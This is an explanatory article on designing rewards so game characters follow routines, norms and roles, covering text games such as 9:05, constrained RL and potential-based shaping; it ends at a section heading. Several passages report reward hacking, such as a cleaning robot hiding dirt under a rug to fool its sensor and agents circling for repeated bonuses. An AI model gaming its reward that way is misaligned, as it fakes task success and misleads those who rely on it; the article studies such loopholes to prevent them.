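# Giving game characters common sense and a role through reward design instead of hand-written rules

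## What does it mean to specify a character by reward instead of by rules?

A non-player character (NPC) is a game character that the program controls, such as a shopkeeper, a guard or an enemy soldier. Studios mostly write NPC behaviour by hand, as rules that pair conditions with actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer instead assigns a numerical reward to what happens in the game, and a learning program, the agent, finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. If the character only has to win, the game's own score can serve as the reward. But designers often also want a character to dress before it leaves for work, wait its turn at a counter, and steal only if it is a thief, and an ordinary game score measures none of this. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to build such behaviour into the reward, at first mostly in small text-only games.

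### A morning in 9:05

Adam Cadre's text game *9:05* (2000) opens in a bedroom with dirty laundry on the floor, cleaner clothes in the dresser and a bathroom next door. The phone rings, and a furious voice tells the player that he is missing a presentation. A player who types "examine me" learns that he is covered in mud and dried sweat. Most people would then wash, although nothing in the opening tells them to. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) reprints this opening to show how much everyday knowledge a reader brings to such a game.

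In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the same scene. In their setting, the character wins by getting to work, and he can leave at once. Showering, changing clothes and eating breakfast do not affect the outcome. An agent trained on the score alone usually walked straight out of the door. It had learned its task correctly, because mud did not affect the score.

Cadre's original complicates the example because what counts as a sensible morning depends on who the character is. The man in the bed is a burglar who killed the homeowner the night before. If he cleans himself up and goes to the office, security guards seize him. A player who knows this drives off down the freeway instead.

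### How studios write characters by hand

A finite state machine moves between a set of states when particular events occur. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe one from the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*, made by their employer, Electronic Arts. A shot on goal moves the goalkeeper from a positioning state to a saving state. The positioning state is itself a state machine, with states for situations such as closing down a striker's angle.

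A behaviour tree is a hand-written branching structure of conditions and actions that determines what an NPC does next. The actions are at the ends of the branches, and the nodes above them control which one runs. A sequence node runs its children in order and stops if one fails, while a selector node tries them in order of priority until one works. The man in *9:05* would need a single sequence in which he showers, dresses, picks up the keys and leaves.

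Utility systems are a form of hand-written rules, but they use numbers, as rewards do. The designer writes formulas that score every available action, and the character takes the highest-scoring action or picks one at random, with the scores as weights. In *The Sims* (2000), the score combined a character's current need for food, rest or company with how well a nearby object would meet it. Because utility scores rank only the actions available at that moment, the designer has to foresee which ranking will produce good behaviour over time. If the designer rewards what happens instead, the character has to learn through training which actions lead to the rewarded events.

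Hand-written characters do roughly what their developers expect, and when one misbehaves, a developer can look for the branch or transition responsible. They also take little computation to run. In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025), Liu, Cann and colleagues at the chip maker AMD compared frame rates in a small shooting game. With ten characters on the map, the game ran at about 156 frames per second under a behaviour tree, 116 under a single learned model, and 101 under a hybrid in which a tree chose between several learned skills. The team had left out optimisations such as running the models in batches, so the gap would probably be smaller in a finished game.

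Hand-written rules cause more problems as a game grows. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed seventeen people who build game characters at large studios, independent studios and industrial research labs. Several described characters that behaved absurdly in scenes nobody had designed them for. One team put a large boss monster on a map meant for small creatures, and it stood there, unable to reach the player. The developers had to script an extra behaviour that moved it away from the player's hiding place to lure the player out. One engineer's utility system worked for tens of creatures but was hard to extend to the hundreds that an online game needed. Designers can also lack control over hand-written behaviour. One could do little more than reorder blocks of behaviour that engineers had written, and had to ask an engineer for anything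 new. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) argues that fixed transitions also let players who have met one type of NPC anticipate and exploit the next.

Studios still use hand-written rules despite these problems. Sestini and colleagues count behaviour trees among the most widely used techniques in game AI today, and their two examples are recent, large-budget games. The *FC 25* goalkeeper runs on the state machines described above. The foot soldiers in *Battlefield 6* run on a behaviour tree and a planner, which works backwards from a goal and chains together actions whose preconditions fit. In their paper, RL replaces only the goalkeeper's positioning or the soldier's movement, and the rest of each system stays the same. Liu and colleagues write that adoption of RL in commercial games "remains slow", though Jacob and colleagues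 had already cited learned creatures in *Source of Madness* in 2020.

Language models have not clearly changed this. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a mapping study of 42 papers, finds that work on behaviour is concentrated in *Minecraft* and that commercial role-playing games appear mostly through player-made modifications. Only seven of the papers compare their characters with scripted dialogue or static NPCs. None of this is a full survey of shipped games, but the two titles from one publisher and the judgement of engineers at two companies agree, even though those engineers have good reason to promote learning.

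### The same behaviour as a reward

Liu and colleagues wrote some of their skills both ways, which makes the difference easy to see. One skill was fleeing. The hand-written version queries the game engine for the best direction in which to run. The learned version has no instruction about direction. The character receives 0.001 for every step, and if the player comes within 1,000 units it loses 1 and the episode ends. Two million training steps later it has a way of running. (In full fights against an aggressive opponent the hand-written tree still did slightly better, winning 59 percent against 53 percent for the hybrid.)

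Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, set out the vocabulary of RL for text games, and it carries over to other games with little change. At each turn the game is in some state, which includes the position and condition of every object. The agent receives an observation, here a few lines of text, and issues an action, here a short command. Its policy is the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. The reward function gives it a number for each state or action. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

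E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at turn t, counting from zero, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Discounting gives the agent in the bedroom scene a reason to skip the shower and breakfast. Peng and colleagues gave 5 points for winning and used a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. Suppose the direct route to work takes seven commands and the route with a shower and breakfast takes sixteen, close to the averages they recorded for agents without and with their method. At the start, the direct route is worth 5 × 0.9⁶, or about 2.66, and the longer one 5 × 0.9¹⁵, or about 1.03. With γ set to 1, the two would be worth the same. A reward only for arriving therefore never favours washing, and under ordinary training settings it penalises every command spent on it.

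Text games are also partially observable, meaning the agent sees only what the game has printed, never the full state. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest, where the right move depends on whether the agent saw a blue key several rooms ago. Manners often depend on earlier events too. Whether it is time to leave the house depends on whether the agent has already showered, which the description of the front door may not mention. An agent that acts only on the latest text cannot reliably learn to wash first, however well the designer has chosen the reward, so agents in these games need some memory of what they have done.

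Reward for getting the job done is the task reward, and in most of this work it is simply the game's score. It tends to be sparse. Côté and colleagues estimate that a typical text game pays out once every ten to twenty steps even to a player who makes no mistakes. Intrinsic reward is reward that the agent computes for itself and adds to the task reward. Originally this usually meant a bonus for curiosity, for reaching places or learning facts that were new. In research on character behaviour the extra term can come from a story, a classifier of social norms or a description of the character's motives. In the simplest form the agent trains on

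r′ₜ = rₜ + α iₜ

where iₜ is the intrinsic reward and α sets how much it weighs against the score. For the man in *9:05* the added term has to make up the 1.63 points that a decent morning costs him.

Rewards appeal to studios because a reward can be easier to state than the behaviour it is meant to produce. Sestini and colleagues argue that a professional goalkeeper who cannot program could still help define the reward for good positioning, and that designers who change their minds can edit the reward and retrain without the risk of breaking complicated state logic. In the 2020 interviews, however, a designer who had worked with RL felt that the method stood between designer and game. Each round of setting a goal, training, watching the result and adjusting took days. The designer also found that the job had become less about the details of the character and more about arranging a world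 in which the wanted behaviour would emerge. A designer can read a hand-written rule, even a wrong one, to see what it makes the character do, but learns what behaviour a reward produces only after training.

### Routines, norms and roles

Peng and colleagues start by distinguishing what an agent achieves from how it achieves it. The man getting to the office is the "what", and his getting there clean, dressed and fed is the "how". The "how" covers several different things, which make different demands on a reward.

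A commonsense routine, such as washing before work, roughly describes how days usually go. It applies to almost any character, involves no one else, and harms no one if skipped. A designer could write down the steps and give the character a small reward the first time it completes each one. This is difficult mainly because a game world contains a great many routines, and nobody has listed them all.

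A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a particular situation. Taking a coat from one's own wardrobe is fine, but taking one from someone else's is theft, even though the player types the same command. A fixed reward for the command will be wrong in one of the two cases, so the reward has to depend on who owns the coat and who is present. Many norms are also prohibitions, and a bonus for finished steps does not teach the agent to refrain from doing something.

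When characters have roles, the same action can deserve a reward for one character and a penalty for another. In *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) built a world called LIGHT, in which every character has a persona describing the role, traits and preferences its behaviour should express. The thief's persona includes the line "I steal food from the townspeople and coal from the blacksmith." Another character is a servant who does as he is told without question. Penalising every theft would suit the servant, but it would train the thief to act against his persona. A reward for roles therefore has to take the character as an input. Otherwise the designer needs a separate reward for each character, and possibly a separate training run, which brings back some of the work that learning was supposed to remove.

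### Why the research gathered in text games

Much of the early work uses three platforms. Jericho, which Hausknecht and colleagues released in 2019, connects learning agents to games written for human players, including *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and gives them the game's score as reward. These games are hard for a machine even when only the score matters. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred change anything in a given situation. Hausknecht and colleagues observe that an untrained agent has no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it. Jericho narrows the choice with templates such as "put _ in _", but a typical game still has around 98 million possible commands. The best agent they tested in 2019 earned an average of 10.7 percent of the available score across 32 games. An agent can learn to win a tiny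 game like *9:05* every time, so researchers can use it to study how the agent wins.

TextWorld generates and runs games. A researcher can set the number of rooms, the objects and the length of the quest. Because the program has access to the complete game state, it can also give rewards for intermediate steps, which a commercial game would not provide. Peng and colleagues used it to build two scenarios, buying clothes and seeing a doctor, in which a character can skip the sensible steps and still succeed.

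The characters come from LIGHT, a game world for which crowdworkers wrote 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters. Each character has a persona of three to five sentences. Characters can get, drop, give, steal, eat, hug and hit, and they have 22 gestures, from applauding to winking. Urbanek and colleagues intended LIGHT for research on dialogue and trained their models on about 11,000 conversations between people playing characters, without using reward. But it also suited the study of norms and roles very well, because "steal" and "hug" are both ordinary commands and every character has a written persona.

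The text medium also helped. Côté and colleagues point out that text abstracts away physical processes, so an agent can learn what opening a door is for without learning to turn a knob. More important for norms, actions in a text game are written in words, as are stories, etiquette books and the material language models learn from. A judgement about theft can therefore be applied directly to the command "steal coal". This is much harder in a big-budget game. The learned soldiers that Sestini and colleagues tested in *Battlefield 6* navigate with a map of 50 by 50 cells, each marked as the soldier, terrain, an obstacle or the destination. To reward such a soldier for waiting his turn at a doorway, a designer would first have to work out what waiting looks like on that map.

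## Why are unspoken norms so hard to write as a reward function?

Even if a game could reliably detect when a soldier is waiting his turn at a doorway, the designer would still have to think of rewarding it, decide how much waiting is worth compared with reaching the destination, and make sure that the soldier cannot earn the same points in an unintended way. Ordinary reward functions also cannot express some requirements, whatever numbers the designer picks. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from robotics, driving simulators and small grid worlds, but one detailed study of how to balance several rules comes from a game company.

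### What the designer leaves out

The obvious way to fix the man's behavior in *9:05* is to reward him for showering, changing and eating. He would then do all three, but he might also leave the water running and the front door open, since neither lowers his reward. People rarely include turning off the tap when they give each other instructions, because they assume everyone knows to do it.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used RL to train self-driving cars. It repeats a warning from earlier AI safety work that leaving something out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If the reward covers progress towards the destination but leaves out the passengers' comfort, the car may learn to accelerate hard and jerkily.

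When a character acts in turns, omitting a courtesy from the reward function can discourage it rather than leave the character indifferent. Discounting penalises every command that earns nothing, as it did the shower in *9:05*, so training tends to remove any time-consuming courtesy that the designer forgot to reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward. Two of the authors watched videos of the robots and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. For a humanoid that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that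 rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In a care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The ratings came from only two people, both authors, so they are weak evidence for fine distinctions, but few people would accept backward hopping as a walk. The ratings also show that how a robot moves is harder to measure than whether it completes the task. The raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 on task completion and 0.54 on whether the movement looked natural.

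Standard advice on reward design does not help with unspoken norms. Sutton and Barto, quoted in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), tell designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. This advice guards against rewarding habits that are sometimes wrong. Thirteen of the 19 driving publications rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, which Knox and colleagues point out are sometimes bad driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. But how a character behaves is part of what a game designer wants achieved. The shower in *9:05* belongs in the reward because the designer cares about it, even if it never helps the man reach the office. The designer then has to list every such thing without knowing when the list is complete.

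### Setting the weights

Once there are several rules, the designer has to decide how much each one counts. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied this at Ubisoft La Forge, a research lab of the game publisher Ubisoft. Their test character has to reach a green tile in a small arena. On the way it must look at a marker 90 percent of the time, stay out of lava 99 percent of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99 percent of the time. The usual method subtracts a penalty at every step on which the character breaks a rule:

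R′ = R − w₁·[not looking] − w₂·[in lava] − w₃·[no energy]

Each bracket equals 1 while the character is breaking that rule and 0 otherwise. R is the main reward, which the character receives for reaching the tile, with small amounts for getting closer. The designer has to choose the three weights.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each penalty weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for three million steps on every combination. When looking at the marker was the only rule, all seven weights produced an agent that obeyed it, and many of these agents also reached the tile efficiently. Adding the lava rule raised the number of combinations to 49, and only two of them, with penalties of 0.10 and 2.0 and of 0.25 and 1.0, produced an agent that kept both rules and navigated well. With all three rules there were 343 combinations, which took about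 a billion training steps, and none worked.

A penalty has to be large enough that the character follows the rule, but not so large that it distracts the character from its goal. The rules also differ in how much they interfere with the goal. A character can look at a marker while walking almost anywhere, but lava lies across its path, so the right penalty for lava depends on how long the detour is.

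The 343 failures do not rule out suitable weights. The grid was coarse, each combination seems to have had only one training run, and Roy and colleagues concede that an expert would search more cleverly. But three rules are very few for a character who lives in a town, and ten rules with seven candidate weights each would give more than 282 million combinations.

Driving research shows how wrong the numbers can be even when everyone agrees on the rule. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions and calculated the total for two trips: in one the car stays safely parked, and in the other it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The other two preferred the parked car, but they still tolerated far too much risk. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving over staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times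 as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.)

### Behaviour that a reward cannot single out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether there are tasks that a Markov reward can't express, even if the designer chooses every reward value perfectly. Markov rewards, which most RL uses, depend on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier.

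One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. In a market version of it, a character visits a bread stall and then a cloth stall, and at each one either haggles or pays the asking price. The designer wants the character to be consistent, and would accept haggling at both stalls or at neither, but not at just one.

Let b₁ and b₀ be the rewards for haggling and for paying at the bread stall, and c₁ and c₀ the same two rewards at the cloth stall. The four possible policies are then worth:

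- always haggle: b₁ + γc₁
- never haggle: b₀ + γc₀
- haggle over bread only: b₁ + γc₀
- haggle over cloth only: b₀ + γc₁

The two consistent policies, always haggling and never haggling, have the same total value as the two inconsistent ones because both sums contain the same four terms, so no choice of reward values can rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. If both consistent policies are optimal, so is every mixture of them.

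*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states that under a Markov reward, certain actions are optimal in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal, however it combines them. So no such reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. The same problem arises with a guard who is supposed to vary his rounds unpredictably.

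The designer can get around the market problem simply by having the game record what the character did at the bread stall, treat that record as part of the state, and give one point at the cloth stall if the character does the same there. Both consistent policies then earn a point and the mixtures earn nothing. The designer could instead choose one temperament and reward haggling everywhere, which is enough unless the character must be free to turn out either way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which revisits the counterexamples, describes the restriction as applying to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space, so enlarging the state space changes the problem.

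Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. But many norms depend on only one or two past facts. For example, the positions of customers at a crowded counter may not show who came first, but a record of arrival order would be enough to reward a character for waiting its turn.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a small, fully known environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either finds a reward that fits or shows that none exists. A designer who could supply that list would already have solved the problem of omission. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which is a problem for a character who has to appear on several maps. These limits are still probably a smaller obstacle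 for game characters than a forgotten rule or a bad weight, because a designer who has noticed the missing fact can usually store it.

### Reward hacking and tuning by trial and error

Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. Knox and colleagues speak of loopholes instead, because they think the term unfairly blames an agent for correctly maximising a flawed function. In a typical case, the agent moves in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly and never reaches its destination.

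In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately gave a cleaning robot a reward with a loophole. The robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and should carry the dirt to a bin. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, so it can also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug. After 500 training episodes, the learned policy used the rug twice and took nothing to the bin.

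*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) measures how often reward functions written by a language model let an agent score highly while failing the task. On 20 tasks that require dexterous handling of objects, this happened with 10.4 percent of the reward functions from a system called Eureka and 4.7 percent of those from another, URDP. Both systems were comparisons for the paper's own method, so the researchers had a reason to look hard for faults in them. Failure at these tasks is fairly easy to see, but a check on success would miss the fault in a character who pushes past others at a doorway, because he still reaches his destination.

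Designers mostly deal with loopholes by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92 percent of the 24 RL experts Booth and colleagues surveyed.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward and choose a learning algorithm for a character on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The character should avoid hunger for as much of a 200-step episode as possible, but it cannot eat while it is thirsty. In their version, a reward function is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. 68 percent overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or its settings, so good results with one setup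 were a poor guide to results with others.

Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to the experts' mistaken tendency to rate how good each situation was on its own, when the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for every step on which the character is fed, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and nothing when it is both. With these reasonable-looking ratings, a character that stands at the water and keeps drinking can collect close to 0.9 at every step, which adds up to more over an episode than it would earn by walking back and forth to the food.

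Tuning is also a poor way to discover a missing norm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns when language models revised rewards over several rounds. The paper's likely explanation is that most rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Adjusting coefficients won't make a character close the front door if no term in the sum refers to the door.

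Some faults in a reward function can be found before any training. Knox and colleagues recommend taking two sequences of events that people would easily rank and calculating which one the reward ranks higher. The score in *9:05* fails this test because, with discounting, it ranks the muddy arrival above the clean one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops the idea into a metric for how closely a reward function matches a person's preferences over behaviour. It warns that the metric can mislead if the stated preferences are not what the person believes. Both checks can only expose faults in behaviour that somebody thought to compare.

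### Limits in place of weights

To avoid bad weights, Roy and colleagues propose that the designer specify how often each behaviour may occur and let the training program find the weights. This is a form of constrained RL, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on other quantities. Researchers had used it mostly for safety, where a robot should respect the limits even while it is learning. The problem is easier in games because a character can fall into lava any number of times during training.

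The designer writes each rule as a small test in code, called an indicator cost. C(s, a) equals 1 if the character shows the behaviour in state s with action a, and 0 otherwise. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer uses 1 − C. The limit has the same form in both cases, which avoids a common side effect of ordinary rewards, where an agent can learn to prolong the episode to collect more bonuses or end it early to avoid penalties.

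The designer then sets a threshold d for each rule. Because the cost is always 0 or 1, its average over a batch of N steps is simply the share of steps on which the behaviour occurred:

J = (1/N) Σᵢ C(sᵢ, aᵢ), with the requirement J ≤ d

"Look at the marker 90 percent of the time" becomes a test for not looking, with d = 0.10, and the lava rule uses d = 0.01. A designer can choose these values of d without knowing the scale of the main reward.

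During training, each rule k has a weight λₖ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The program trains the policy to maximise

L = J_R − Σₖ λₖ (Jₖ − dₖ)

where J_R is the expected main reward. It also keeps adjusting the multipliers. In the basic version, with a step size β, the update is

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + β(Jₖ − dₖ))

Suppose β is 0.1 and the character looks away from the marker 30 percent of the time, when the limit is 10 percent. The multiplier then rises by 0.02 at each update, which increases the penalty for looking away. Once the character looks away only 5 percent of the time, the multiplier falls by 0.005 per update and the main reward regains influence. Training therefore finds the weights in a single run and can change them as the character improves.

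The basic version has a weakness. If the character takes a long time to discover how to obey a rule, that rule's multiplier keeps growing until the updates become so large that learning breaks down. Roy and colleagues therefore normalise the multipliers so that together with the weight on the main reward, λ₀, they always add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The program now adjusts the underlying numbers z, and the extra term a₀ leaves a share for the main reward. To test this, the team gave a character the impossible rule of never touching the ground for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one. Performance collapsed without normalisation, but with it the multipliers stayed bounded and training remained stable.

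Normalising the multipliers causes a problem when there are many rules. While the character is breaking several of them, their multipliers take up nearly the whole total, leaving almost no weight for reaching the tile. Roy and colleagues therefore add a success requirement, which they call a bootstrap constraint, such as reaching the goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. They then weight the main reward by λ₀ or the multiplier for success, whichever is larger. If the character keeps failing to reach the goal, the main reward, which includes small rewards for moving closer, gets more weight. Once the character succeeds and keeps the rules, λ₀ becomes the weight again.

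### What happened in the two game worlds

In the arena, Roy and colleagues used up to five rules. The character could look away from the marker at most 10 percent of the time and be off the ground at most 40 percent. It could spend at most 1 percent of the time in lava, 1 percent above a speed limit and 1 percent below the minimum energy. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Without the rules, the character learned to navigate quickly but broke all five. When they imposed one rule at a time, it followed that rule and still solved the task.

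With all five limits in place, the character obeyed every rule but did not reach the tile. It had settled into trivial behavior and could not improve without first breaking a rule. Adding the success requirement solved this, and the bootstrap version learned much faster. These runs lasted ten million steps, about three times as long as each run in the search over weights, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, a single run handled five rules, while 343 shorter runs had failed with three.

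The second test used OpenWorld, a much larger generated map with buildings, mountains, tunnels, lava and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. Roy and colleagues kept four of the rules, tightened the lava limit to 0.1 percent, and lowered the success requirement to 80 percent. After up to 50 million steps, the character reached its goals and respected the limits. This evidence is weaker because the paper presents it only as learning curves and doesn't report the number of seeds. It still shows the method working on terrain that resembles a commercial game's.

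The arena character may have succeeded partly because its inputs included how often it had shown each behaviour so far in the episode and how much time remained. If it had looked away too often, it could use this information to make up for it later. The same kind of added memory removes the haggling problem.

### What the designer still has to supply

A threshold limits how often a behaviour may happen, but not when. "Steal on at most 1 percent of steps" would allow an honest servant one theft in every hundred steps, and it would let a thief rob his friends as readily as strangers. The designer can write a narrower test, such as one for stealing from a friend, but must then think of the distinction in advance. Limits also do not help when the designer omits a rule, because the character will behave as it did before in the situations that rule would have covered.

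Osei could measure the cleaning robot's deception exactly only because the designer of the world had anticipated both of the robot's tricks. To close the loophole, Osei penalized the robot for each use of the rug and for still holding undelivered dirt at the end of an episode. In this small world, every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has gone into the bin, under the rug or into the robot's hands. The gain in sensor reward therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalties, so the penalties account for all the reward the robot gained by deception.

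After retraining, the robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces. This is weak evidence for constrained RL in particular, because the penalty stayed fixed at 2.0 and was not adjusted by a multiplier. The retrained robot also had 800 episodes instead of 500, and it learned from examples of honest cleaning that the paper describes only for this version. Osei tested a single layout. In the final run, the robot was also penalized once although it had covered nothing. By Osei's definition, this means it ended the episode holding dirt, yet the paper describes the policy as free of episodes ending this way.

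Roy (2024), in his doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that there is no universal solution and that designers have to choose a method to suit each application. Constrained RL suits rules that a program can check. A game engine already stores where the lava is, which way a character is facing and how much energy it has, so each of the Ubisoft rules takes little code to test. Waiting one's turn takes more code, because the program has to record who arrived first and recognise what counts as a queue. A test for rudeness or ingratitude would depend on what an action means to the people present, which a game engine does not normally store.

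## When does an added reward change what a character does?

Most of the methods in the following sections add an intrinsic reward to the task reward, which is a form of reward shaping. Its effect depends heavily on when the game gives the extra reward and whether the character can collect it more than once. For example, a badly designed bonus can keep the man in *9:05* in the shower indefinitely, while the form of bonus with the best mathematical guarantee does not get him any cleaner.

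### A bonus for showering

Suppose that work is seven steps away and gives a reward of 5, and that the discount factor γ is 0.95. A reward that arrives on the nth step is multiplied by γⁿ. (The earlier sums started the count at zero. Doing that here would scale every figure equally, so no comparison would change.) Going straight to work is worth 5 × 0.95⁷, or about 3.49.

The shower is a three-step detour. It pays a bonus b on the third step, returns the man to where he started, and leaves the state of the game unchanged. One shower followed by work is worth

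0.95³ b + 5 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.857b + 2.99

This beats going straight only if b is more than about 0.58. If the designer chooses 0.6, one shower and then work comes to 3.51, which looks like success. But the man is now back in the same state with the same choice, so a second shower is worthwhile for the same reason as the first. Two showers and then work are worth 3.52, and showering forever is worth

0.6 × 0.95³ / (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 3.61

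Tuning b cannot fix this. Below the threshold he never washes, and above it he never leaves.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short track in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move, moving forward and then back gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually collects more than 100.

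To fix this, the game can store a fact in its state, "has showered", that is false at the start of the morning, and give the reward b only when that fact becomes true. With b at 0.6, showering once and leaving is still worth 3.51, but a second shower takes three steps and adds no reward. Any b above 0.58 now works, and a very large b does no harm because the man can collect it only once. As in the market stall example, the agent must be able to see the stored fact or remember showering. Peng and colleagues built a related safeguard into Story Shaping, which rewards only newly added facts.

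The effect of the reward also depends on which fact the game records. If it records "is clean" instead of "has showered", and gives the reward whenever the man becomes clean, he can roll in the mud and wash again to get more reward.

A penalty for each step he begins while dirty avoids that trick, but whether it gets him to shower depends on the length of the walk. At seven steps from work, a shower spares him four dirty steps, so a penalty above about 0.165 per step makes showering worthwhile. If work were three steps away, no penalty would be large enough, because he could reach the office and end the episode by the time he finished washing.

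### Bonuses that cancel out

The mud trick would also fail if the game charged the man as much for getting dirty as it paid him for getting clean. Potential-based shaping applies this idea to the whole game. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives a bonus for each change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. On Klassen's track the potential rises by 3 with each forward move, so moving back subtracts the 3 that moving forward added. Going back and forth therefore gives the same total reward as it did without the bonus.

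Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the theorem and its conditions. The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along any sequence of states:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) with a plus sign, and the second, once multiplied out, contains it with a minus sign. Every later potential cancels in the same way. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

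γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a game that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which removes the first term. In a game that goes on forever, discounting shrinks that term to zero, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. Every policy therefore receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Adding this bonus to every policy's value cannot change which policy is best.

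*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential is incorrect.

The shower shows what this means for manners. Give every state in which the man is clean a potential of 1, and give dirty states and the end of the game a potential of 0. Finishing the shower pays 0.95. Each of the next six steps costs 0.05, since 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05, and arriving at work costs 1. With discounting, the three parts come to

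0.815 − 0.216 − 0.599 = 0

The clean trip is still worth 2.99 and the muddy one 3.49. A potential of 100 would change nothing, because the man would lose the larger bonus by the time he reached the office. The designer could let him keep a bonus by giving the final state a potential of 1 when he arrives clean, but this breaks the condition on final states and amounts to an ordinary reward for arriving clean.

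A potential-based bonus therefore cannot make a character follow a norm that the task reward does not already favour. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and a designer who wants the man to wash needs a different best policy. If the two routes earn the same score, as they do here without discounting, the bonus leaves them tied. The 1999 paper also proved a limited converse. No other form of bonus that depends only on single transitions preserves the best policy in every possible game world, though another bonus may do so in a particular game.

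Potential-based shaping can speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating how much future reward each action will bring in each state. He proved that giving the agent the bonus has exactly the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to every starting entry for state s. The potential is a first guess about how good each state is. An agent that starts with a high estimate for clean states will try the shower early, then learn from the score that it is not worth the time. A good guess shortens the search, and Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state. Researchers at Microsoft have used potential-based shaping to train game characters.

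Wiewiora's result applies to agents that store their value estimates in a table and choose actions by the differences between those estimates. The theory is less accurate for neural networks. Bahrpeyma describes experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well the shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference. A potential-based bonus might therefore still affect the final behavior of a character that trains for a limited time, but a designer cannot rely on that.

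A designer can still use the theorem by redefining the task. The designer first adds the one-time reward for showering to the task's reward, then adds a potential-based bonus to help the agent learn the combined task. The theorem guarantees that this bonus won't change which behavior is optimal when both showering and the score count.

### From curiosity to character

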